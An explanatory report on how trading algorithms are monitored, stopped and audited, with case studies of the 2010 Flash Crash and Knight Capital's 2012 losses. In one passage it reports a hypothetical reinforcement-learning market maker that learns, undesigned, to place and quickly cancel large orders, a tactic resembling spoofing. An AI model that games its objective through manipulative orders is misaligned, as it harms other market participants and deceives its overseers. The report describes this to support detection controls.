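# Explainability, feedback controls and audit trails in the oversight of trading algorithms

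## How trading algorithms are watched, stopped and audited

A trading algorithm is a computer program that decides at least one feature of an order to buy or sell a financial instrument, such as its timing, price or size. Banks, hedge funds and specialist trading firms use them to trade shares, bonds, currencies and derivatives. Professional trading without them is now the exception, according to the *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) from the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the national authorities that oversee EU markets. About 63% of the hedge funds in a 2025 survey by the magazine The TRADE used algorithms for more than half of their trading, as Cocksedge reports in *Beyond the Data*.

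ESMA counts trading as algorithmic if a program chose the price or the size, even when a trader authorises every order. The definition excludes programs that only point out opportunities for a trader to act on by hand, and programs that only forward orders to a trading venue.

A faulty algorithm can send thousands of orders before anyone reads the first alert, so the people responsible for it need ways to stop it quickly and find out afterwards what happened. They rely mainly on explanations, feedback controls and audit trails. An explanation gives the reason the algorithm acted. A feedback control measures the algorithm's behaviour or the state of the market to check whether the algorithm is within bounds, and acts when the measurement crosses a limit. An audit trail shows what the algorithm did, using time-stamped records that link orders, changes, cancellations and trades to the person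 or system that made them. One tool cannot replace another, because a complete record of orders may not show why a model sent them, and a limit can stop an order that nobody can explain.

### The path of an order

Suppose a currency dealer that quotes buying and selling prices to clients all day wants to sell a large holding of euros. Its system resembles an example in *AI in Trading* (2026), a review of current practice by the Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB), an industry-led body that writes standards for wholesale markets.

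The system takes in market prices, the dealer's own positions, and text such as news, central bank publications and analyst reports. A large language model condenses the text into a score for market mood. Language models respond too slowly to be used close to trade execution, so the dealer uses this one only to produce a signal, several steps earlier. A second layer of models works on the signals. Some predict prices or client demand, others compare the dealer's holdings with the risk it is willing to bear, and others estimate how much a sale would cost. These models keep adjusting to live data, and ESMA warns that many small recalibrations can together make a model behave differently from the version the firm tested.

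The execution algorithm takes the result, say a decision to sell 50 million euros, and works out how to split the whole order (the parent order) into smaller ones (child orders), and when and where to place them. At this stage, FMSB's dealer uses reinforcement learning, a method in which a program learns by trial and reward.

Before a child order leaves the firm, it goes through pre-trade controls, which are automatic checks independent of the models. A price collar rejects prices too far from the market. Other checks cap an order's value, its volume, the number of messages the firm sends and the number of times a strategy can repeat unattended. Traders can override a soft block, which only warns them, but not a hard block, which stops the order. ESMA wants firms to apply the size limits to the parent order, to each child order and to the running total of the children. The running total matters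 because a looping algorithm can send a thousand small orders, each acceptable by itself, and sell far more than anyone intended.

Orders that pass the checks go to the trading venue. Its order book lists the outstanding offers to buy and sell, and its software matches them, usually by best price and then by time of arrival. The dealer can cancel an order until it is matched. After that, a counterparty holds the other side of the trade, and the dealer generally needs the venue to annul it.

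| Stage | Who can step in | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Market data | Monitoring staff can cut off a stale or faulty feed | The data as the firm received them, with times |
| Model's signal | The model's owner can withdraw it or freeze its updating | Model version, inputs, output |
| Execution algorithm | The trader can pause it or change its settings | Settings, parent order, child orders |
| Pre-trade controls | The check blocks the order; risk staff can tighten the limit | Blocks, warnings and overrides |
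| Order book | The firm or its broker can cancel open orders; the venue can pause trading | The venue's log of orders, changes and cancellations |
| Completed trade | The venue can sometimes annul it | Price, size, time and parties |

The venue produces its log in the course of matching orders, but the evidence near the top of the table survives only if the firm saves it. Replaying a decision requires that evidence, because it means running the model again on the recorded inputs to see whether it makes the same decision. FMSB treats being able to reproduce outputs under equivalent conditions as the minimum for validating a model. Continuous updating makes this harder, since the version that acted at 10:14 may no longer exist at noon unless the firm kept a copy.

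ESMA uses "trading strategy" to mean a set of decision logic that pursues one objective, perhaps through several algorithms at once. A firm can group many instruments and venues under one strategy or claim to run thousands of strategies. In either case, a supervisor will struggle to trace a burst of bad orders to the logic that produced it.

### Who does the stopping

The trader in charge of an algorithm and a risk function independent of that trader both monitor it in real time. ESMA does not count the head of the trading desk as independent, because the traders work for that person, or an IT department, because it lacks the authority to challenge a trader. When an alert comes in, monitoring staff can cancel particular orders or switch off the algorithm in one instrument, in one market, for one client, or everywhere. The most drastic response is the kill switch, which cancels a firm's or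 an algorithm's open orders and stops new ones.

When clients trade through a broker's connection to the venue, the broker applies its own pre-trade controls to their orders. Only the broker may set or change these controls, and it bases the limits on each client's credit and risk. The broker's controls are separate from any the clients run, so they still apply if a client's checks fail.

A trading venue sees the orders of every firm that trades on it, which no single firm does, but it does not see the models that generate those orders. It can reject orders that break its rules. It can also apply a circuit breaker, which is a pause or price limit that binds everyone trading an instrument or a market. A circuit breaker works even if no one knows which firm is at fault.

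Supervisors, the public authorities that oversee firms and venues, rarely stop a single algorithm themselves, because orders do not pass through them. Instead, they require firms and venues to have working controls, as European law sets out in detail, and they examine the records afterwards. That examination is much slower than trading. After a flash crash in Nordic markets in 2022, ESMA and the national authorities jointly reviewed pre-trade controls in 2024. They found that most firms had built the controls into their trading, but that firms ran and governed them differently and not always robustly. The resulting guidance came out in February 2026. *Regulators deploy AI tools for market supervision* (Davis, 2026) reports that some authorities now use AI to monitor exposures and communication.

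### The parts of a feedback control

Pre-trade checks, kill switches and circuit breakers share a structure. A sensor measures something, such as the price of an order, the loss since morning or the number of messages per second, and a limit sets the acceptable range. When the measurement crosses the limit, a decision made by rule or by a person's judgement leads to an action, which may be rejecting or cancelling orders, pausing trading or shutting down the algorithm.

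Each part takes time, and unwanted orders accumulate during the delay. Suppose a broken algorithm sends 50 orders a second worth €20,000 each, or €1 million a second. If the sensor refreshes once a second, a member of staff needs 90 seconds to understand the alert and decide, and the cancellation takes two seconds, the firm sends €93 million of unwanted orders. With an automatic decision, it sends about €3 million. A pre-trade control avoids this build-up by holding each order until it is checked, but the check covers only what its designers chose to measure at that point.

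Choosing where to set the limit is a harder problem than speed. Suppose a firm runs 200 algorithms on 250 trading days a year, or 50,000 algorithm-days, and five of those contain a real fault. A limit tight enough to catch all five might also trip on 1% of the healthy days. The firm then gets about 500 false halts a year, a hundred for every genuine one, and staff will learn to dismiss the alerts without investigating. A looser limit that trips on 0.1% of healthy days cuts the false halts to about 50 but may miss a fault or two. False halts also do harm, because a dealer that stops quoting leaves its clients without a price and may leave its own positions unhedged.

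One way to manage this trade-off is to set a soft block at a lower threshold, where a false alarm takes only a moment of the trader's attention, and a hard block at a higher one. ESMA also expects firms to count how often each control triggers and to use the counts when they revise the limits. It considers it good practice to measure the market impact of orders during the session and adjust the controls accordingly. These adjustments need care, because if an algorithm is itself moving the market, a limit that follows the market may loosen when it should stay in place.

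Checks on individual orders can miss some faults. FMSB describes a hypothetical market-making program that continuously quotes prices to buy and sell and uses reinforcement learning. The program learns that its real orders fill more easily if it places large orders on the opposite side of the book and quickly cancels them. Nobody designed it to do this, and the practice resembles spoofing, a form of market manipulation. Each order could pass every check on price and size, so to catch the behaviour a firm needs a control whose sensor monitors sequences of orders and cancellations.

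### What an explanation explains

Interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand how a model works from its structure or internal state. Explainability is the ability to give an understandable account of why a model produced an output, including by methods applied afterwards. A short decision tree is interpretable because anyone can trace a path through it. A deep neural network is mostly not interpretable, so analysts apply a separate explanation method to the finished model. Feature attribution methods, for example, divide a model's output among its inputs to show how much each contributed.

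Explanations can also be global, describing the whole model, or local, describing a single decision. *Explainable AI in Finance* (Wilson, 2025), a report for the CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, illustrates both with a model that predicts monthly returns from six characteristics of 218 stocks. Across the whole model, the price-to-earnings ratio was the most important input on all three measures shown. The local explanation of one prediction showed that the company's large market value had added about 0.003 to the predicted return. A global explanation suits a supervisor who asks what a strategy generally responds to, but it could easily mislead someone investigating one disastrous order, who needs a local explanation.

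Wilson pairs built-in interpretability with global explanation and after-the-fact methods with local explanation, but it is safer to treat the two distinctions as separate. The same report includes an after-the-fact method that describes the whole model by shuffling the values of one input and measuring how much the model's accuracy drops.

What a person can inspect depends on the kind of program:

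- A rule-based algorithm leaves its code, in which a programmer can find the line that produced an order.
- A model trained on data leaves numerical parameters, which a person can read as reasons only when the model is small and can otherwise only probe by varying the inputs.
- A reinforcement learning system also leaves the reward it learned to pursue and its history of trials, so a person can check what it was optimising even when its individual choices remain obscure.
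- A trading agent, a system built on a large language model that gathers information and chooses or places trades over several steps, leaves its instructions, the documents it read, its calls to other software and its own written reasons.

An agent's written reasons need checking against the other evidence, even though they look like the best evidence because they are already in plain language. In *Agentic Trading*, a survey of 185 studies, Xia, You and colleagues (2026) note that an agent's rationale reflects what it executed only if the firm ties the agent to verifiable inputs and keeps structured logs of its decisions.

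Practitioners and supervisors disagree about how much oversight should rely on explanation. FMSB argues that there are practical limits to explaining complex models, and that firms should concentrate on monitoring outputs and on independent controls. If a model forecasts a price, the firm can compare the forecast with the actual price even if no one can say which input drove the forecast. ESMA holds that trading algorithms should be explainable and that firms must be able to explain how AI affects the algorithms' decisions. FMSB's argument calls for some caution because it speaks for the firms that would have to produce the explanations, but it seems right about price forecasts. The argument is weaker for another case in the same review, in which a pricing tool reads a dealer's notes on a client and recommends a worse pricing tier, and the dealer cannot tell the client why. No later event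 will show whether that recommendation was correct or fair. Speed also limits the use of explanation. Wilson lists instant, understandable explanations during fast transactions among the unsolved technical problems, so for now explanations are mostly useful before a model goes live and after something has gone wrong.

### Where firms use AI in trading

FMSB sorts the uses of AI in trading into three groups. Support tools, which typically do not touch the market, draft research or turn a client's chat message into a trade ticket. Input modules, which practitioners mention most often, supply forecasts of price, volume or liquidity to a larger conventional system. In the third group, AI is part of the system's logic, for example when a router chooses the venue for each child order. FMSB found no fully autonomous trading systems in wholesale markets, and practitioners were not aware of generative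 AI trading directly. Its evidence comes from discussions with its members, so it describes practice but does not measure how common each use is.

A few days later, ESMA published *AI adoption and trends in securities markets* (2026), based on answers collected in the third quarter of 2025. Of the 836 uses of AI it covers, ten were in algorithmic trading and three in high-frequency trading. Firms classed 5% of all uses as highly autonomous. These numbers probably understate the use of AI in trading. Of the 728 respondents, a third had ten employees or fewer, 319 were from Portugal and Malta, and eight were from the Netherlands, where several of Europe's largest electronic trading firms are based. Firms may also have left out older machine-learning models that they no longer think of as AI.

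Later evidence shows agents spreading quickly while people keep authority over trades. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), published in late October, is the fourth survey in its series with the Financial Conduct Authority. Jakubowski (2026) reported 86% adoption in *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption*. *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 that relayed Financial Times coverage of the same survey, reported that 80% of respondents had deployed AI agents and 2% had given them a high degree of autonomy. Fewer than one in ten expected agents to execute trades within a year, and JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater did not allow AI to decide trades on its own. About 100 firms completed the full questionnaire, and their answers were self-reported.

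In November 2026, Lyudvig (2026) reported in *AI Adoption Accelerates in Capital Markets, but Autonomy Remains Limited* that nearly half of the firms in a survey of capital markets had generative AI in production, but with limited autonomy. The same month, human traders told St. Clair (2026), in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*, that the risk of rogue agents and the value of personal relationships would keep them in work for a while, though they have a stake in the question. Researchers have gone further than the firms. Of the studies that Xia and colleagues collected, 80 describe systems that choose trades or portfolios, with the consequences played out in historical tests, simulations or live markets.

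Some firms are already building records for agents. *Citadel Securities, Two Sigma and Bridgewater Detail AI Use Cases* (Robinson, 2026) describes how the hedge fund Two Sigma automatically tracks who owns each agent and which tools it can access. Many other firms depend on models they did not build. In the British survey, outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that firms considered most important. Only 24% of firms claimed a deep understanding of such systems, and 81% relied mainly on the supplier's assurances about safety. These firms will find it hard to explain a bought-in model's decision, but they can still cap and log its orders. ESMA also expects them to be able to suspend an outsourced algorithm without the supplier's consent.

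## The Flash Crash of 2010: an automatic pause and a slow reconstruction

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the main US stock indices were already down more than 4% when they fell another 5–6% within minutes, then rebounded almost as quickly. The recovery from this "Flash Crash" began after an automatic five-second pause in one futures market. Supervisors took nearly five months to work out what had happened, and parts of their account are still disputed.

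That account is a joint report by the staffs of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees US share trading, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures. The sequence below relies mostly on the edited summary in MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010), and all times are New York time.

### From 2:32 to 3:00 p.m.

The crash began in E-mini S&P 500 futures, contracts that follow the S&P 500 share index and trade only on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME). Worries about Greek government debt had unsettled the market all day. By 2:30 p.m., outstanding buy orders for E-minis had fallen from nearly $6 billion in the early morning to $2.65 billion.

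At 2:32, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its shareholdings against further falls. The joint report does not name the company, but the press widely identified it as Waddell & Reed, of Kansas. Its execution algorithm was set to sell at 9% of the volume traded over the previous minute, without regard to price or time, and completed the order in about 20 minutes. For an earlier sale, the company had combined manual trading with several algorithms that took account of price, time and volume, and had taken more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts.

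High-frequency traders, firms that trade very often and hold positions briefly, probably bought the first batches. They built up a net holding of about 3,300 contracts, then sold about 2,000 of them between 2:41 and 2:44. The E-mini lost about 3% in those four minutes. Arbitrageurs, who profit from price gaps between related markets, bought the cheaper futures and sold shares and index funds, and their selling spread the fall to the stock market.

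From 2:45:13 to 2:45:27, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts, mostly among themselves, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. Offers to buy fell to about $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level, and the price dropped another 1.7% in 15 seconds. At 2:45:28, CME's software paused trading in the E-mini. When trading resumed five seconds later, the price steadied and soon began to climb.

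A second crisis was starting in individual shares. The sudden fall had triggered automatic pauses in the systems of many firms that normally stood ready to buy and sell. Some came back with worse prices or smaller quantities, and a significant number withdrew. Sell orders kept arriving, including stop-loss orders, which tell a broker to sell once a share falls to a chosen level. With the real buyers gone, some orders reached stub quotes, placeholder prices as low as a cent that market makers post to meet a duty to quote at all times.

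The Dow Jones index reached its low at 2:47 p.m., down 9.16% from the previous close, according to *Testimony Concerning the Severe Market Disruption on May 6, 2010* (Schapiro, 2010), which the SEC's chairman gave to Congress five days after the crash. Procter & Gamble shares were down about 37% at their lowest. Most prices were back to plausible levels by 3:00. The exchanges then cancelled more than 20,000 trades, in over 300 securities, made at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40.

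### How selling fed on its own volume

The 9% rule was itself a feedback control. It measured market volume and adjusted the selling rate to keep the order small relative to the market. This works as long as the volume comes from other people's trading. If the algorithm's own sales generate volume, the algorithm responds by selling faster.

A simple model shows how strong the effect can be. Let V(t) be the number of contracts traded in minute t, and B the number that would trade without the algorithm. The algorithm sells a share s of the previous minute's volume. Each contract it sells sets off k contracts of trading, counting the sale itself and the resales that follow. Then:

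V(t) = B + ks·V(t−1)

If volume settles, V(t) and V(t−1) both equal B/(1−ks). With s = 0.09 and k = 8, ks is 0.72 and volume settles at about 3.6 times B. Once ks reaches 1, at k ≈ 11, each minute's extra volume produces at least as much again in the next minute, and volume in the model grows without limit. The table gives volume as a multiple of B.

| Minutes after the algorithm starts | k = 1 | k = 8 | k = 12 |
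|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.09 | 1.72 | 2.08 |
| 5 | 1.10 | 3.07 | 7.34 |
| 10 | 1.10 | 3.48 | 16.65 |
| Eventually | 1.10 | 3.57 | No limit |

These values of k are illustrations, and the real figure must have changed from minute to minute as traders joined in or withdrew. The model also ignores prices. Still, in the burst of trading at 2:45, 27,000 contracts changed hands for a net purchase of 200, which shows that volume can multiply with almost no new buying. The blog post *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010) also interprets the joint report as describing such a loop.

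The company's selling rate fits the pattern. It sold about 35,000 contracts in the 13 minutes before 2:45, or 2,700 a minute, and the remaining 40,000 in about six minutes, or 6,700 a minute. A fixed cap would have broken the loop, because if the algorithm could never sell more than c contracts a minute, volume could not exceed B + kc. A cap set at the pace of the earlier five-hour sale would have been about 250 contracts a minute.

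Volume was also a poor guide to how much the market could absorb. In *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash*, the SEC official Gregg Berman (2010) reported that the number of E-mini orders close to the current price stayed stable for most of the afternoon, and that the gap between buying and selling prices stayed narrow. Traders could see both of these, but the full order book, which the CFTC examined afterwards, showed total offers to buy falling from about 100,000 contracts at the start of the day to 15,000 by 2:40 and about 1,000 a few minutes later.

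### Five seconds without trading

A control called Stop Logic triggered CME's pause. In a thin market, one stop-loss sale can push the price down to the level of the next stop-loss order, whose sale pushes it down further. When a trade would set off such orders, Stop Logic estimates how far they would move the price. It suspends trading if the price would move outside a preset range, which was six index points for the E-mini.

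Suppose the price is 1,056 and traders have left stop-loss orders to sell 1,000 contracts at 1,055. If the book holds offers to buy only 900 contracts between 1,055 and 1,045, the sales would exhaust them and push the price down at least 11 points. Stop Logic would pause trading before the first of those sales. IFM (2011), a training body for the futures industry, instead says that a widening gap between buying and selling prices triggered the pause on 6 May, another sign that the book held few orders.

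During the pause, traders could enter, change and cancel orders, but CME's software did not match them. This helps when buyers exist but react more slowly than sellers. In continuous trading, each sale takes the best remaining offer to buy, however low, before anyone can post a better one. During a pause, new offers collect, so trading restarts with more offers to buy. A pause works the same way whether the sales come from a hedge, a mistake or a manipulator, so the exchange did not have to know the cause. Advocates of market-wide stops for AI agents rely on similar reasoning. If the fall had reflected real news, the price would have resumed falling after the five-second delay.

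The sequence of events supports this explanation. The company's algorithm kept selling until about 2:51, faster than before, and the price rose anyway, so the pause cannot have worked by removing the seller. One episode is not enough to show that the price would have kept falling without the pause, but it began to rise within seconds of trading resuming with more buyers and fewer sellers.

The market-wide circuit breakers did not halt trading because the Dow fell slightly less than 10%, their lowest threshold. Under the rules of the time, even a 10% fall would not have halted trading after 2:30 p.m.

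The firms' private pauses had the opposite effect to CME's. Stop Logic held back buyers and sellers together, while a firm that paused its own system removed its offers to buy and left everyone else's sell orders in the market. Withdrawing could be prudent for each firm, but together the withdrawals left some shares with no buyers. The New York Stock Exchange also slowed trading in many of its listed shares while other exchanges carried on. Schapiro reported disagreement over whether the slowdown drew in buyers or drove orders elsewhere.

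### Why the reconstruction took nearly five months

The CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) appeared twelve days after the crash. The full findings followed on 30 September, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

The CFTC assembled the E-mini futures data in a few weeks because all the orders went through CME. The share data took longer because shares traded on many venues, each with its own formats, conventions and databases. Berman said a dedicated SEC team worked on the problem for three months and did not have a single usable database until mid-August. The data included more than 17 million trades in listed shares between 2:00 and 3:00.

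The team wanted a record of every order on every venue, showing who sent it, what route it took, whether it traded or the sender cancelled it, and the state of the market at that moment. No such comprehensive record existed. Even matching a trade with the quoted price at the same instant proved very difficult. People who knew the data warned that nobody could reconstruct the day to the millisecond, so the team mostly worked minute by minute. This was enough to establish that buyers ran short in futures before they did in shares, but it could miss events that lasted less than a minute.

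The records also could not show why firms had stopped buying. Teams of 20 or more SEC staff interviewed trading firms, brokers, fund managers and exchanges from June to mid-August. Firms said that they had hit their own risk limits, or had not known whether the prices on their screens were real. The staff had expected them to cite the New York Stock Exchange's slow trading and exchanges that had stopped routing orders to one another. The firms gave their answers weeks after the event and had reputations to protect, but they provided an explanation that the order data could not.

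Berman said that with a consolidated audit trail he could have given his speech a few months earlier. This seems optimistic, since the interviews also took until mid-August. But with better data, the interviewers would probably have known whom to see and what to ask.

### Rival explanations

The first theories included a mistyped order, unusual trading in Procter & Gamble and a cyberattack. By 11 May, Schapiro's staff had found no evidence for any of them, though they could not yet rule out the mistyped order. Attention then moved to the E-mini. FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe* reported that the preliminary report had singled out a firm that sold without buying between 2:32 and 2:51.

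CME disputed the emphasis on that firm as soon as the full report was out. CME Group (2010) defended the sale as a legitimate hedge. It said the sale made up less than 5% of sales in the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall, and that more than half of it took place while the market was rising. CME had an interest in defending its market and its customer, but its figures agree with the official timeline.

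But they do not rule out the loop. If an algorithm sells 9% of the previous minute's volume and volume doubles, its sales make up only 4.5% of the current minute's volume. Its share therefore shrinks just when the trading it has helped set off is growing fastest. Berman similarly replied that the order's individual sales did not line up with every price move because the order worked by changing other traders' behavior over several minutes.

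The CFTC economist Andrei Kirilenko and co-authors examined those other traders using CME's records of individual transactions, and found that high-frequency traders did not change their pattern of trading when prices fell. On this evidence, high-frequency traders did not start the crash, but their habit of buying and quickly reselling added to the selling pressure once larger buyers were scarce. *Crash Cart*, a statement by CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010), concluded that there was "no one culprit".

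In April 2015, US authorities accused Navinder Sarao, a trader in west London, of contributing to the crash by spoofing, or placing large sell orders that he meant to cancel. They said his orders made up between 20% and nearly 30% of all offers to sell E-minis for part of the day of the crash. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016. His plea established the manipulation but not how much of the crash it caused, and the authorities said he switched the program off at about 2:40 p.m., just before the steepest fall. The sale of 75,000 contracts into a thin market remains the better-supported trigger, though Sarao's orders may have helped to weaken the market beforehand.

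The case also shows that investigators with a good record still have to know which pattern to look for. CME's log contained Sarao's orders and cancellations from the start, and the CFTC had the E-mini data within weeks, yet the joint report did not mention spoofing.

### Price bands on individual shares

The first reform was a trial rule introduced in June 2010, within weeks of the crash. It paused trading in a large company's shares for five minutes across all US venues if the price moved 10% within five minutes. This common pause replaced scattered private ones. But the pause began only after trades at bad prices had happened, and a single erroneous trade could trigger it.

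Limit up-limit down, which the exchanges began to introduce in April 2013, blocks those trades in advance. The system averages a share's price over the previous five minutes and sets a band around the average, usually 5% either way for large companies and wider for smaller companies or low-priced shares. If the average is $40, no trade can take place below $38 or above $42. When the lowest offer to sell falls to $38, a 15-second countdown begins. If buyers accept those offers or the sellers cancel them before it ends, trading continues. Otherwise, the share's main exchange declares a five-minute pause in trading on every venue.

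A one-cent stub quote lies far outside any such band, so this rule would have prevented the most absurd trades of 2010. Because the band moves with the average, a share can still fall a long way if it falls gradually. Berman supported the idea in 2010 but noted that it treated the symptom and not necessarily the cause, since it would not stop an order from overwhelming the buyers or the buyers from leaving.

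The bands can also cause trouble. On 24 August 2015, when US shares opened sharply lower, the bands triggered nearly 1,300 pauses in 471 shares and exchange-traded funds. Many of the pauses were in funds. Arbitrageurs normally keep a fund's price in line with the value of the shares it holds by trading one against the other, and they struggle to do this when either has stopped trading.

### The Consolidated Audit Trail

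The second reform, a Consolidated Audit Trail, was meant to fill the gaps in the data. The SEC proposed it three weeks after the crash, adopted Rule 613 requiring it in 2012, and approved the exchanges' plan for it in 2016. The exchanges reported it complete in July 2024, fourteen years after the proposal.

According to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026), brokers and exchanges report when an order originates or arrives, where they route it, and every change, cancellation and trade. The older system for requesting data from brokers covers only completed trades, so supervisors cannot use it to detect spoofing.

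The operator links the reports by the plan's "daisy chain" method. Suppose a broker receives an order, labels it A1 and sends it to a second broker. The second broker reports receiving A1, relabels it B7 and sends it to an exchange, which reports a trade against B7. The operator joins A1 to B7 and B7 to the trade, then gives the chain one identifier. A separate code lets supervisors follow one customer across several brokers.

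Supervisors depend on clocks to put different firms' orders in sequence. Rules the SEC proposed in November 2026 would require firms to keep most clocks within 50 milliseconds of official time, and within one second for manual orders, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026). Brokers already work to the same tolerances. If one clock is 50 milliseconds fast and another is 50 milliseconds slow, they differ by a tenth of a second. The audit trail took in 154 trillion events in 2024, or about 26 million a second if they all fell within normal trading hours. Supervisors can trace one order's path with confidence, but they may not be able to tell which of two firms acted first.

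The trail covers shares and listed options but not futures, so it would have shown the collapse in individual shares in 2010 but missed the E-mini orders that came before it. It also does not record the model or the inputs behind an order, whereas European order records at least identify the algorithm responsible.

Cost has been the main objection to the audit trail. In 2016, the SEC expected it to cost about $55.8 million a year to run, but the exchanges initially budgeted $248 million for 2025. Much of the overrun comes from the volume of data, since the plan had assumed 14.6 trillion records a year, less than a tenth of the 2024 figure. XBRL's *SEC pushes ahead with cost reductions to consolidated audit trail* (2026) describes the cost cuts the SEC has since allowed, including shorter data retention and less processing. The budget for 2026 is about $156 million.

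Privacy advocates and parts of the industry also objected to a single database that tied trades to named investors. The American Securities Association, which represents smaller financial firms, called it a "honeypot" for hackers and a tool for warrantless surveillance (Randall, 2026, *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*). In January 2026, the SEC ended the collection of names, addresses and birth years. Supervisors can still follow a customer's code through the trail but must ask brokers separately for the name behind it. This seems a reasonable compromise because reconstructing a crash rarely requires names at the outset, although it will slow some investigations of manipulation.

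The courts have threatened the way the industry pays for the records more than the records themselves. A federal appeals court threw out the funding arrangement in 2025. The SEC approved a revised version in March 2026 (*Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving an Amendment*, 2026), and opponents challenged it within days. A separate lawsuit in Texas disputes the SEC's authority to require the audit trail at all.

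On 20 November 2026, the SEC proposed to repeal Rule 613, take over the trail from the 29 exchanges and associations responsible for it, and fund it with money from Congress. Brokers and exchanges would keep reporting substantially the same data. SIFMA, the securities industry's main trade association, had asked for this in *It’s Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT*, and it welcomed the proposal (SIFMA, 2026). In June, FINRA (2026), the industry body that oversees US brokers and whose subsidiary runs the system, had defended the need for a consolidated trail. Comments are due by 25 January 2027, and the existing trail remains in operation in the meantime. The change would end the dispute over industry fees but make the trail depend on annual funding from Congress.

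## Knight Capital in 2012: 45 minutes without a working stop

On 1 August 2012, two weeks after the SEC adopted its rule for a Consolidated Audit Trail, the broker Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders to US stock markets. Knight took 45 minutes to stop them and lost more than $460 million. At the time, it handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, for itself and for its customers.

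The main account is the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which settled the case fourteen months after the incident. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings, so no court tested them, but they are detailed and Knight cooperated with the investigation.

### An old function on the eighth server

The fault was in SMARS, a router that took parent orders from Knight's other systems, split them into child orders and sent these to exchanges and other venues, depending on how many shares were available.

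The New York Stock Exchange was due to open a new programme for small investors' orders on 1 August, and Knight wrote new router code so that its customers could take part. The code was meant to replace Power Peg, a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. To mark orders for the new programme, Knight reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting, that had once switched Power Peg on. Setting the flag to "yes" started the new function on servers with the new code, but it started Power Peg on any server that still had only the old code.

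Power Peg had once counted the shares traded for each parent order and stopped when the order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counting step to an earlier point in the router's code and did not retest Power Peg. If anything switched Power Peg on again, it would keep sending child orders even after the parent order was complete.

Knight installed the new code in stages from 27 July, and a technician missed one of the router's eight servers. No second technician checked the work, and no written procedure required a check. The old code had been harmless for nine years because nothing activated it. Reusing the flag would have been safe if Knight had removed the old code from every server.

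### 212 customer orders, 4 million trades

After the market opened at 9:30 a.m., seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly and the eighth ran Power Peg. A customer's order for 500 shares, for example, should have produced a few child orders totaling 500. Power Peg instead kept sending child orders in rapid succession. Another part of Knight's systems recorded that the customers' orders were complete but did not pass this information to the router.

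Power Peg processed 212 small customer orders, which led to about 4 million trades in 154 stocks. These trades totaled more than 397 million shares, an average of nearly 1.9 million per customer order. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 of the stocks. In the other 74, it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares that it would have to buy back.

In 37 of the stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half of all volume and the price moved by more than 10%. This probably explains much of the loss, because Knight drove up the prices of the shares it bought, drove down the prices of those it sold, and then had to reverse the trades. The loss was about 7% of the combined $6.65 billion in positions.

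The router also marked many short sales, meaning sales of shares that Knight did not own, as ordinary sales. Market records therefore included these orders but misclassified them.

### The warnings Knight had

The first warnings came at about 8:01 a.m., an hour and a half before the market opened. Orders Knight had received for early trading under the new programme caused an internal system to send automatic emails to a group of staff. By 9:30 the system had sent 97 emails, which mentioned the router and described the error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. Nobody used them to diagnose the problem after the open either.

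The SEC concluded that Knight could have prevented the whole episode if it had monitored these emails. However, someone reading them at the time might not have seen why a disabled function mattered, particularly one that Knight had retired nine years earlier.

Once trading began, senior staff saw large positions building up in one of the firm's accounts. The account collected positions from several sources, including trades the firm's systems could not match to a customer's order, so staff could not quickly tell where the new positions came from. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block orders. The firm's main risk display showed positions only after the trades had happened, did not show the limits or raise alerts, and lagged when trading was heavy.

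Knight's unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second that morning. At that pace, an automatic block tied to the $2 million limit would have tripped within about a second. A limit that tight might also have tripped on ordinary mismatches, but even a $100 million limit would have stopped the router in about 41 seconds. Knight already used this kind of control in one of its trading groups, which had strategies that shut down automatically when they crossed a profit-and-loss limit.

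The most useful missing control was a comparison between the orders entering the router and the orders leaving it. For each customer order, this check adds the shares already traded to those in open child orders, and blocks any new child order that would take the total above what the customer asked for. If a customer wants 500 shares, 400 have traded and 100 are in open child orders, the check blocks the next child order. It does not depend on how the router works, so it would work just as well on a router built from a neural network.

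Most of Knight's checks for erroneous orders applied before orders reached the router, when the orders were still correct. The firm also limited order prices to within 9.5% of the best price in the market, but this limit did not cover orders that arrived before the open for the opening auction, including the 212 orders.

### A repair that made things worse

Knight had no procedure for responding to a serious incident, and its technology staff looked for the fault while the router went on trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Undoing the latest change is a sensible first guess after a software release, but the fault came from the server that lacked the new code, so the removal caused more customer orders to activate Power Peg.

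Knight's staff could inspect every line of the router's code. With enough time, a programmer could trace the failure from the flag to Power Peg to the missing count, and the SEC's findings set out that path in full. Under pressure that morning, however, the staff acted on the wrong explanation, and having readable code did little to help anyone stop the router. It did make the failure easier to explain afterwards, and a retest in 2005 might have caught the defect.

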